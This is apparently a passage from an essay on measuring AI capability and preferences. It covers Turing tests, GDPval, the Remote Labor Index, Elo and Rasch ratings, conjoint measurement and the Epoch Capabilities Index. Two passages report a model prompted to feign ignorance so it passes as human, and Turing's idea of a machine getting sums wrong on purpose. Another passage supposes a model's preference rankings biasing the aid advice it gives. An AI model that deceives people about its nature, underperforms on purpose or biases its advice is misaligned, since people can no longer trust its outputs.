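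### Explaining the missing effort

Suppose a model decides how hard to work by weighing what it stands to gain. Extra effort is worthwhile if

w · b · v > c,

where w is how much the effort raises the chance of winning, b is the model's degree of belief that the sponsor will pay, v is the value of the outcome to the model compared with no prize, and c is the cost of the effort. A thousand lives worth 100 to the model, with a one per cent chance that the sponsor is real, create the same incentive as one life worth 1 with a certain sponsor. The experiment can reveal only the product, so belief and value are mixed together, as they are in Savage's theory.

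If b is close to zero, the null result isn't evidence about preferences. A commenter on Ackerman's post suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful causes had changed behaviour within the same prompts, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value. The first point isn't decisive, because a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons may hold back whenever they are mentioned, even if it doesn't believe the offer. The giraffe estimates are better evidence against disbelief as a general explanation, since the models acted on a stranger's promise to donate. Still, a $1,000 prize from a user is easier to believe than a sponsor who will save a thousand lives because of an essay. Asking each model how likely the sponsor is to pay, as Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities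 of illness, would test the explanation directly.

It's also possible that the utilities aren't preferences at all. A flower show judge can rank fifty roses with perfect consistency without wanting any of them, and the models may likewise be using associations learned in training to report which outcomes are better by common standards. This fits the wording of Slama and colleagues' question, and it explains why the rankings predict advice so well and performance so poorly. It fits the giraffe estimates less easily. The user had asked for accuracy, but the models' views about good causes still influenced the answer, which suggests they were doing more than ranking outcomes.

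The combined results best fit the explanation that models have something like preferences, but that these mainly affect what they pick and have little effect on how well they work. Developers train assistants to give good help whoever benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may overwhelm any influence of preference on performance. Similarly, a court interpreter may hope that the defendant goes free and still translate both sides equally well. In terms of the inequality, this would mean that the model doesn't weigh the prize when it decides how hard to work. The explanation is incomplete if the Bitcoin results hold up, and nobody has run both kinds of test on the same models with the same outcomes. It also depends on a contested view of preference. Ackerman regards motivating behaviour as a defining feature of human goals and values, and on that view a ranking that never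 affects effort isn't a preference.

Ackerman also concludes that preferences found through forced choices are probably not a safety concern, even when they look misaligned. That goes too far, because giving biased advice takes no more effort than giving honest advice. A model that ranks people of one nationality above another may write equally good essays whichever group the prize would help, yet still follow that ranking when it recommends where to send aid.

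## Replacing a person with a machine as a test of capability

A tester can also keep the job fixed and change who does it. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then supposed that a machine took the man's place. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when the man played.

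The test measures whether replacing a person with a machine changes the interrogator's error rate. If interrogators are wrong in 30 per cent of games between a man and a woman, they need to be wrong in 30 per cent of games with the machine, not 50. The result holds only for similar interrogators and conversations of similar length. In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning.

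### Picking the human

Most later experiments leave out the woman and ask the interrogator which of two witnesses is a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. The interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages. Some systems received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a shy 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

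| System | Persona | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69.2 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | Yes | 45.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | No | 26.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 27.7 | 42.1 |
| ELIZA | No | 18.3 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o | No | 16.7 | 25.4 |

The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. Interrogators who were only guessing would have picked it half the time.

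Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, and GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed in both groups of interrogators when they had the persona. But if swapping the person for the machine had made no difference, interrogators would have picked each as the human about equally often. GPT-4.5's overall win rate was 73 per cent, so interrogators could tell it apart from the person but labelled the two the wrong way round. Llama's overall rate of 56 per cent is nearer to a tie, although its rates in the two groups differed by almost 20 points.

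Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games against online workers, which is not significantly below half. But the sample is small, and the data are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 32 to 53 per cent, so this is weak evidence that the model does as well as the workers.

The comparison rate matters even more when the judge sees only one witness, as in Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, but they took real people for human 67 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 fell short of Turing's standard.

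Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the three-party games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human, so the persona prompt told the model not to pretend to know a lot. A system can therefore fail by being too able, and Turing similarly suggested that a machine would have to get some of its sums wrong on purpose. Jones and Bergen say the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person unnoticed, and conclude that it tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

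### Swapping the product

Employers mostly care about the work itself, so newer tests compare what people and machines produce without revealing which produced it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *GDPval*, at OpenAI. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. One asks for a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and monitor goes.

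For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's deliverable with the human one, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because a model's style could identify it, and Grok's deliverables sometimes included its name. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was judged as good as or better than the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models in the first round, at 47.6 per cent. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, and the best model in later results scored roughly 74 per cent.

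A score of 50 per cent on this measure looks like parity but is a little below it, because ties count for the machine. Suppose two equally good professionals competed and the graders called a share t of the comparisons a tie. Each would win half of the rest, so each would score

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2.

With ties in a fifth of comparisons, equals would score 60 per cent.

The latest figures no longer compare models with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks to rate models against one another, and Claude Opus 5.5 led in late 2026. The ratings show which models do the tasks better, but not whether any does them as well as an accountant would.

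For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected whole projects instead, mostly by buying past work from freelancers. The 240 projects include redesigning an engagement ring around a new stone and animating a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company. They took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $632.60. The researchers left out work that involves physical labour, dealing with clients or a long wait to see results.

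Trained evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, using the client's brief. They give the AI's work 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, 3 if it is also better overall, and 1 otherwise. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. The first figures below come from the paper, the middle ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which runs the grading.

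| When | System | Automation rate (%) | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 | 43 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 50 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | 51 |

The top two differ by one project. The rise since 2025 is also partly due to the greater resources agents were given. In the first round, each agent could spend at most $30 per project. By mid-2026 the testers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts.

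Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that a majority vote of three evaluators gives 94.4 per cent agreement. When nearly every project fails, this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree 95.1 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), because both would reject almost everything.

GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 70.9 per cent of tasks in GDPval and 2.5 per cent of those in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, with the full context in the prompt, while the Remote Labor Index has many design, video, audio and 3D modelling tasks. Under Bridgman's principle, the two benchmarks measure different capabilities, so "matches professionals" is ambiguous unless the jobs are named. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and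 Burnham (2026) expect scores on both to track real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a profession could be automated.

### Work that nobody set as a test

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to its agents, sorted by how long each would have taken a person. Between March and October, the share that agents finished on their own rose from an estimated 23 per cent to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 per cent to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*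 also reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication tasks and 58 per cent for analysis.

These tasks are more realistic than those in any benchmark, but nobody held them constant. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. The effect could be large. Suppose agents only monitor training runs, where they succeed 79 per cent of the time, and write serving code, where they succeed 25 per cent of the time. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 per cent of their tasks, their overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 per cent, even though they are no better at either task.

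OpenAI also asked its researchers directly about this swap. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. That trade-off is an exchange rate in the sense used earlier for language models, and it has the same weakness, because nobody had to make the trade.

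Epoch AI, a research group, graded AI models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it expects of people. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A follow-up, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), covered six models, none of which met the standard for an employee. Partial credit doesn't show that a model can replace a person, because somebody still has to finish a design that meets two-thirds of the requirements.

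### What a tie depends on

Whether two products count as equal depends first on who judges them and how closely they look. One Remote Labor Index project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured block. A judge who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

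The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its acceptance rate on older models matched the human rate of 3.3 per cent. On newer models, the judge accepted far more work than people did. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25 per cent for people, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so its scores could be used to rank models but not to count acceptable projects.

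Expert human judges disagree too. On GDPval, two human graders reached the same verdict 71 per cent of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with human experts about as often, on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, but so small a sample leaves a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Judges also weigh different things. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 excelled at layout and appearance, and GPT-5 at accuracy. A panel that gave less weight to appearance might have ranked GPT-5 above Claude.

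A tie in quality also leaves out what each product costs. *GDPval* considers a procedure in which a professional tries the model first and does the job personally if the result is unsatisfactory. Let H be the cost of the professional's own work, m the cost of running the model, r the cost of checking its output, and w the chance that the output is good enough. With a single try, the expected cost is m + r + (1 − w)H. This is below H whenever

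w > (m + r)/H.

If the job takes seven hours, checking takes one and the model costs almost nothing, the model is worth trying once it succeeds more than one time in seven. A machine far below a professional's level can therefore save money. The reverse can happen when running the machine is expensive. If Fable 5 had spent its whole $150 budget on a Remote Labor Index project of average price, it would have needed to succeed at least 24 per cent of the time, even with free checking, and it succeeded 15.8 per cent of the time. (The testers chose the cap so that agents would seldom reach it, so the true threshold was lower.)

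The third difference is supervision. Fortune (2026), citing an earlier OpenAI post, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If those tasks count as successes, the researcher was replaced by an agent working with a researcher. GDPval helps the machine in another way, by putting in the prompt all the context that a new employee would have to find. Scores fell when the researchers removed some of it.

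### Three products, two ties

Suppose a magazine compares a freelance illustrator's drawings with those of an AI system, Q, finds no difference, and switches to Q. A year later, it compares Q's drawings with those of a cheaper system, R, finds no difference, and switches to R. Readers who saw the illustrator's drawings beside R's could still see at once that R's are worse.

Suppose F is better than Q by 0.25, and Q is better than R by the same amount, in the units of Thurstone's model, where the difference between two impressions has a variance of 1. Judges then prefer F to Q about 60 per cent of the time, Q to R equally often, and F to R about 69 per cent of the time. The magazine collects 50 judgements for each comparison and declares a difference when one side gets at least 33, the usual threshold for a result unlikely to be luck.

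| Comparison | Expected votes out of 50 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| F against Q | 30 to 20 | Tie |
| Q against R | 30 to 20 | Tie |
| F against R | 35 to 15 | F is better |

With 500 judgements per comparison, the magazine would have detected both small steps. But more judgements don't help if the judge can't perceive differences below some threshold. Duncan Luce illustrated this in 1956 with 401 cups of coffee, each containing a hundredth of a sugar cube more than the one before. People can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but they can tell the first cup, which has one cube, from the last, which has five.

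Indifference of this kind breaks the weak order on which the simplest representation theorem rests, because a ≽ b and b ≽ c no longer guarantee a ≽ c. Luce replaced the weak order with a weaker structure, the semiorder. Nothing beats itself, and two further conditions hold for any products a, b, c and d:

- If a beats b and c beats d, then a beats d or c beats b.
- If a beats b and b beats c, then a beats d or d beats c.

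Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that for a finite set these conditions are enough for a numerical representation with a fixed threshold δ, in which

a beats b if and only if f(a) > f(b) + δ.

With δ = 1, the values 1.6, 0.8 and 0 for F, Q and R reproduce both ties and the one difference. The values 1.9, 0.95 and 0.1 do too, so these results don't determine the values exactly.

Q ties with F, but R loses to F, which shows that Q is better than R even though no judge can see the difference when comparing them side by side. To establish that two products are equal, a tester has to find both that they tie with each other and that they get the same results against everything else.

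In Artificial Analysis's late-2026 ratings, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1866 points (±26), Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 1838 (±23), and Qwen4 Max has 1809 (±24). If the errors are independent, the 28-point gap between Opus and Sonnet and the 29-point gap between Sonnet and Qwen are within their combined margins of error, which are about 35 and 33 points. The 57-point gap between Opus and Qwen is larger than its combined margin.

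### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block, an American philosopher, argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that intelligence cannot simply be the ability to converse sensibly. Suppose that programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time the interrogator types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line from it. The machine would answer as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. If he is right, two systems can behave identically and still differ in intelligence because of how they produce their answers.

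Block's table would be impossible to build for a long conversation. If the interrogator has only a thousand possible messages at each turn, the machine needs 10¹² entries for its fourth reply and 10⁸¹ for its twenty-seventh, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block answered that this doesn't matter, since a definition of intelligence has to cover machines that are possible in principle. In 2007, Stuart Shieber replied that passing the test could be treated as evidence of intelligence instead of a definition of it. He argued that a machine of realistic size that keeps up a long enough conversation can't be using a table, so it must have some more general way of producing answers. This argument is weaker for shorter tests. Jones and Bergen's games had a median of eight messages. If the interrogator sent four of them, and had a thousand possible messages each time,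 the table would fit in a large data centre.

In practice, a model may act as a partial lookup table, because its training data may have included some of the test tasks. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason.

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that companies advertising high scores on behavioural tests are repeating Turing's approach, and that there are hard limits on what anyone can infer about intelligence from behaviour. He wants researchers to stop chasing scores and study the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. The essay's subtitle cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people aim at it.

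A client can argue that if the measurements on a finished floor plan are right, it doesn't matter whether an architect, a language model or a lookup table produced them. Researchers also need behavioural evidence to interpret evidence about mechanisms. Gilg and colleagues, for example, could treat a direction inside Gemma as a representation of preference only because they had checked it against the model's choices.

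A client's judgement of a floor plan covers only that floor plan. Employers can hire people after a few hours of interviews and work samples because human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. Someone who can write good serving code, for example, can almost certainly launch a training run. OpenAI's agents succeed at launching training runs about a third of the time and at writing serving code a quarter of the time, yet they monitor runs well. Because their abilities don't go together in the familiar ways, a tester must either sample each kind of work separately or understand the system well enough to predict which successes will carry over to other work.

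## Ratings from contests and test items

Comparing an AI system's work with a person's requires someone to do the job first, which takes days for many jobs. Testers can also rate AI systems' capability without any human work for comparison. They can have the systems compete and calculate ratings from the wins, or they can set test questions and estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. Both methods use essentially the same formula. The formula always produces numbers, but equal gaps between them may not correspond to anything equal in the systems.

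### Ratings from wins

On a typical voting site, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each competitor a positive strength v and sets

P(A beats B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

This is Luce's ratio rule with contests in place of choices. Elo ratings, which take their name from the chess player and physicist Arpad Elo, express strength on a logarithmic scale. With v = 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, the formula becomes

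P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

The odds that A wins are therefore 10^((R(A) − R(B))/400). A lead of 400 points makes the exponent 1, so A wins at odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent of the time. A model that gets 75 votes out of 100 against another has odds of 3 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. The 28-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the ratings quoted earlier would mean a win rate of 54 per cent under this formula.

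The formula uses only differences between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. The 400 is also a convention, and using 200 instead would halve every gap between ratings.

Ratings have the same limits as Luce's rule. They require the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, so no ratings can reproduce a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A rating also depends on the pool of competitors. If every model improved but the win rates between them stayed the same, no rating would change, even though users would be getting better answers.

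### Questions as opponents

A tester can avoid this last problem by having the systems face fixed questions. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that the chance of a right answer depends only on the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty β:

P(right) = exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β)).

Rasch's formula is the simplest in item response theory, a family of models psychologists developed for exams. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is one half. It is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula, with the question as the opponent and a right answer as a win. According to *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, Andrich derived the equivalence in 1978, starting from a version of Thurstone's model with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. One unit of ability (θ) equals about 174 Elo points.

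The formula can be used to compare systems that have never taken the same test. Suppose system X scores 50 per cent on an easy test and system Y scores 50 per cent on a hard one, and that the questions within each test are equally difficult. A third system takes both tests and scores 90 per cent on the easy one and 10 per cent on the hard one. Its odds of a correct answer fall from 9:1 to 1:9, a factor of 81, so the hard test is ln 81, or about 4.4 units, harder. Because X and Y each score 50 per cent, their abilities equal the difficulties of their tests, so Y is about 4.4 units above X. This gives a testable prediction that Y will score about 99 per cent on the easy test.

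The calculation works because a question's difficulty cancels out of any comparison between two systems:

ln(odds for Y) − ln(odds for X) = (θ(Y) − β) − (θ(X) − β) = θ(Y) − θ(X).

If the formula holds, the gap between two systems is the same whichever questions the tester picks. Rasch called this property "specific objectivity".

### How an ordering can yield equal intervals

Fitting a normal curve instead of a logistic one gives slightly different ability estimates from the same answers, and both curves may fit well. Deriving equal intervals without assuming any curve would be more convincing. The theory of additive conjoint measurement shows when this is possible. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version in 1960, and Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published another in 1964 with weaker, purely algebraic assumptions.

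Suppose we trust only the order of the success rates, not their size. We then have an ordering over pairs, each consisting of a system and a test. An additive representation gives each system a number φ and each test a number ψ, higher for easier tests, such that

(a, p) ≽ (b, q) if and only if φ(a) + ψ(p) ≥ φ(b) + ψ(q).

Equal intervals come from trade-offs between the two factors. Say that a small system does exactly as well on an easy test as a medium system does on a middling one, and that the medium system does exactly as well on the easy test as a large system does on the middling one. Then

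φ(medium) − φ(small) = ψ(easy) − ψ(middling) = φ(large) − φ(medium).

The two steps in ability are equal because the same increase in difficulty offsets each of them. This comparison replaces the method used for weight, which is to put two weights together in one pan of a balance.

The ordering must satisfy two testable conditions. Independence requires that if one system does better than another on one test, it does better on every test, and that if one test is easier than another for one system, it is easier for every system. Double cancellation applies to any three systems, A, B and C, and three tests, easy, medium and hard. If A on the medium test does at least as well as B on the hard one, and B on the easy test does at least as well as C on the medium one, then A on the easy test must do at least as well as C on the hard one.

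These success rates (in per cent) pass both conditions.

| System | Hard test | Middling test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 90 |

The rates rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. Because 30 is more than 20 and 80 is more than 70, double cancellation requires 60 to be more than 40, which it is. The order of all nine cells can be reproduced by adding a number for the system to a number for the test, for example 0, 1 and 2.5 for the systems and 0, 2 and 4 for the tests.

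Now swap the 60 and the 40.

| System | Hard test | Middling test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 90 |

Independence still holds, but double cancellation fails, because A gets 40 on the easy test and C gets 60 on the hard one. No additive numbers can fit. The first two comparisons require

φ(A) + ψ(middling) > φ(B) + ψ(hard) and φ(B) + ψ(easy) > φ(C) + ψ(middling).

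If we add them, φ(B) and ψ(middling) cancel, leaving φ(A) + ψ(easy) > φ(C) + ψ(hard), which contradicts the table.

Satisfying both conditions is not enough to fix the intervals. The numbers 0, 1 and 1.2 for the systems and 0, 1.1 and 2.2 for the tests also fit the first table. The step from B to C is one and a half times the step from A to B with the earlier numbers, but a fifth of it with these. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) point out in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that larger tables can satisfy both conditions and still have no additive representation.

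Narens and Luce give sufficient conditions for measuring systems and tests on interval scales with a common unit. The ordering of system-test pairs must be a weak order that satisfies independence and a form of double cancellation stated in ties. No difference may be infinitely larger than another. For any pair and any system, there must also be a test that would bring that system exactly level with the pair. Real benchmarks come in a short, fixed list, so this last condition is an idealisation.

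### Does a Rasch fit establish the structure or assume it?

Rasch's formula has the additive form because it sets the logarithm of the odds of success equal to θ − β. In *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*, Vessonen uses it to calculate success rates for four abilities and four difficulties, and the resulting table satisfies both conditions. The dispute is over what a tester learns when real answers fit the formula.

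Vessonen argues that a good fit is evidence for an interval scale, because the representation theorems give the conditions that would justify the scale and tests of fit supply evidence that those conditions hold. Perline and colleagues add that a probabilistic formula has the practical advantage of coming with statistical tests. Conjoint measurement theory makes no allowance for chance, so a single unlucky reversal in a table counts as a violation.

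One program fitted Rasch's formula to the records of 490 released prisoners, scored on nine yes-or-no items such as whether the person had had parole revoked. Another program searched for the increasing transformation of the same data that came closest to additivity. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.997, so the logistic curve was not forcing a result that conflicted with the order of the data. But in a stricter check, the difficulty of six of the nine items shifted with the ability of the group, which shouldn't happen if the formula is right.

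The psychologist Joel Michell called psychometrics, the science of mental testing, pathological because, he argued, it assumes mental attributes are quantities and disguises the fact that nobody has tested this. Borsboom and Mellenbergh, in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), reply that the charge applies to older test theory but is largely irrelevant to item response models. Andrew Kyngdon objected instead that the Rasch model doesn't start from any genuine system of observed relations. Observers see right and wrong answers, while the probabilities in the orderly table come from the model's formula. Borsboom and Zand Scholten, in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), concede that fitting the model does not automatically produce a conjoint representation. They hold that it could in principle, depending on what one accepts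 as an observed relation, which they regard as an unsettled philosophical question.

A least-squares fit of the formula to the log odds in the failing table above gives abilities of −1.15, 0 and 1.15. These look like three evenly spaced systems on an interval scale, although no additive scale exists for that table. The fitted success rates differ from the observed ones by at most eight percentage points. With 50 questions per test, a standard chi-squared test would not reject the fit, and the violation of double cancellation could be due to chance. With 500 questions per test and the same success rates, the chi-squared test would decisively reject the fit.

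A fit can be evidence for the structure if the data could have contradicted it. A tester who reports the program's ability estimates without checking this has assumed the structure. Double cancellation is still worth checking directly, because a test of overall fit combines many assumptions and rarely shows which one is wrong.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

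score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. The fit doesn't change if we add a constant to every C and D, or divide every C and D by some number and multiply every α by it. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, so its zero and unit have no meaning by themselves.

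The slopes have a consequence for conjoint measurement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at 140 (%) | Expected score at 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39 | 59 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25 | 72 |

WeirdML is easier than ARC-AGI for a model at 140 on the index, but harder for a model at 150. This violates independence, so the theorem on additive representations can't justify treating the index's intervals as equal. That treatment depends instead on the assumption that the log odds of a model's score rise linearly with capability on every benchmark.

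The index also assumes that one number describes a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, beat its predicted score on a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The single number still predicts most scores fairly well. Because the method uses average scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

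### When "progress has sped up" means something

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time and found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. On the published scale, the rates are about 8 and 15 points a year, a similar ratio. Changing a scale's unit or zero does not change the ratio of two rates, so the claim that progress nearly doubled in speed is meaningful on an interval scale. Epoch AI therefore treats relative changes in slope as informative and absolute slopes as meaningless.

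The claim loses its meaning if we can trust only the order of the models. Suppose the best model's index rises by 8 points in each of two years and by 15 in each of the next two. The table shows the same models on two other scales, the natural logarithm of (index − 110) and the expected score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 122 and a slope of 0.2.

| Year | Index | Logarithmic scale | Expected benchmark score (%) |
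|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 1.39 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 122 | 2.48 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 130 | 3.00 | 83.2 |
| 3 | 145 | 3.56 | 99.0 |
| 4 | 160 | 3.91 | 99.9 |

The models are in the same order in all three columns. Progress speeds up on the index, which gains 16 points in the first two years and 30 in the last two. On the logarithmic scale, the gains are 1.61 and then 0.91, so progress slows down. Gains in the benchmark score slow even more sharply because the score runs into its ceiling.

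The benchmark column is a poor scale because it has a ceiling, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks to get past such ceilings. The logarithmic column has no ceiling, though, and with suitably reshaped curves it would predict every score exactly as well as the index does. The index has simpler curves, which is a reasonable ground for preferring its scale, but the models' results don't require that choice.

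Rescaling can also turn steady progress into exponential progress. Ho and colleagues found that the length of task a model can handle, measured in human working time, grows roughly as exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). If C rises by 0.55 units a year, the tasks become about 7.6 times longer every year. METR, a research organisation, estimates such lengths from its own fitted curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that Epoch AI's index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an external unit, but that this makes it harder to interpret.

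Some claims about progress hold on any scale that keeps models in the same order. If an open model reaches a closed model's level nine months later, and the lag used to be fifteen months, the lag has shrunk on every such scale. The reduction in computing power needed to train a model of a given capability doesn't depend on the scale either. Ho and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year, although their estimates range from no reduction to fiftyfold. Comparisons between two groups over the same period can also hold. Epoch AI reports that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If both groups started from the same level, the group that rose faster is ahead on any scale that keeps the order.

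The evidence for the acceleration is weaker than it appears from the ratio of 1.95. Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. The historical ratio was also just below the twofold threshold they had set. Part of the slow period falls before 2023, and Epoch AI considers its estimates for those years highly uncertain.

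Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of four measures: the main index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the logarithm of METR's task lengths. These three measures are not independent. The benchmarks behind the main index probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues say, and the logarithm of the task lengths is nearly a linear function of that index. A common cause is still plausible, because progress sped up at roughly the time reasoning models arrived.

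### Saying what the number measures

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that any score presupposes a theory of capability, which evaluators usually leave unstated. Reporting average accuracy, for example, treats every question as equally informative. An item response model with varying slopes treats some questions as more informative than others, so it can give different ability estimates to two systems with the same accuracy.

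Suppose a test has two questions, both of difficulty 0, one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 0.5. System X gets only the steep question right, and system Y gets only the shallow one right. Both score 50 per cent, but the best-fitting ability is 0.86 for X and −0.86 for Y, because a right answer to the steep question is stronger evidence of ability. Under Rasch's formula, where all slopes are equal, the two systems would tie, because the ability estimate would depend only on the number of right answers.

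Jo and Wilson also describe alternatives to treating capability as a single number, such as cognitive diagnostic models, which represent it as a list of skills that the test-taker has or lacks. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, so somebody with only one of these skills can get it right only by guessing, while somebody with both may still make a mistake. If two systems have different skills, neither need rank above the other. This describes the way AI systems often differ better than a single number does, but the tester must decide beforehand which skills each question needs.

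Their most damaging point for all of these models concerns error. The theories come from human testing and treat mistakes as random noise around a true ability. An AI system's results also shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the temperature setting and the surrounding text. In the simplest case,

observed score = true score + effect of phrasing + random error.

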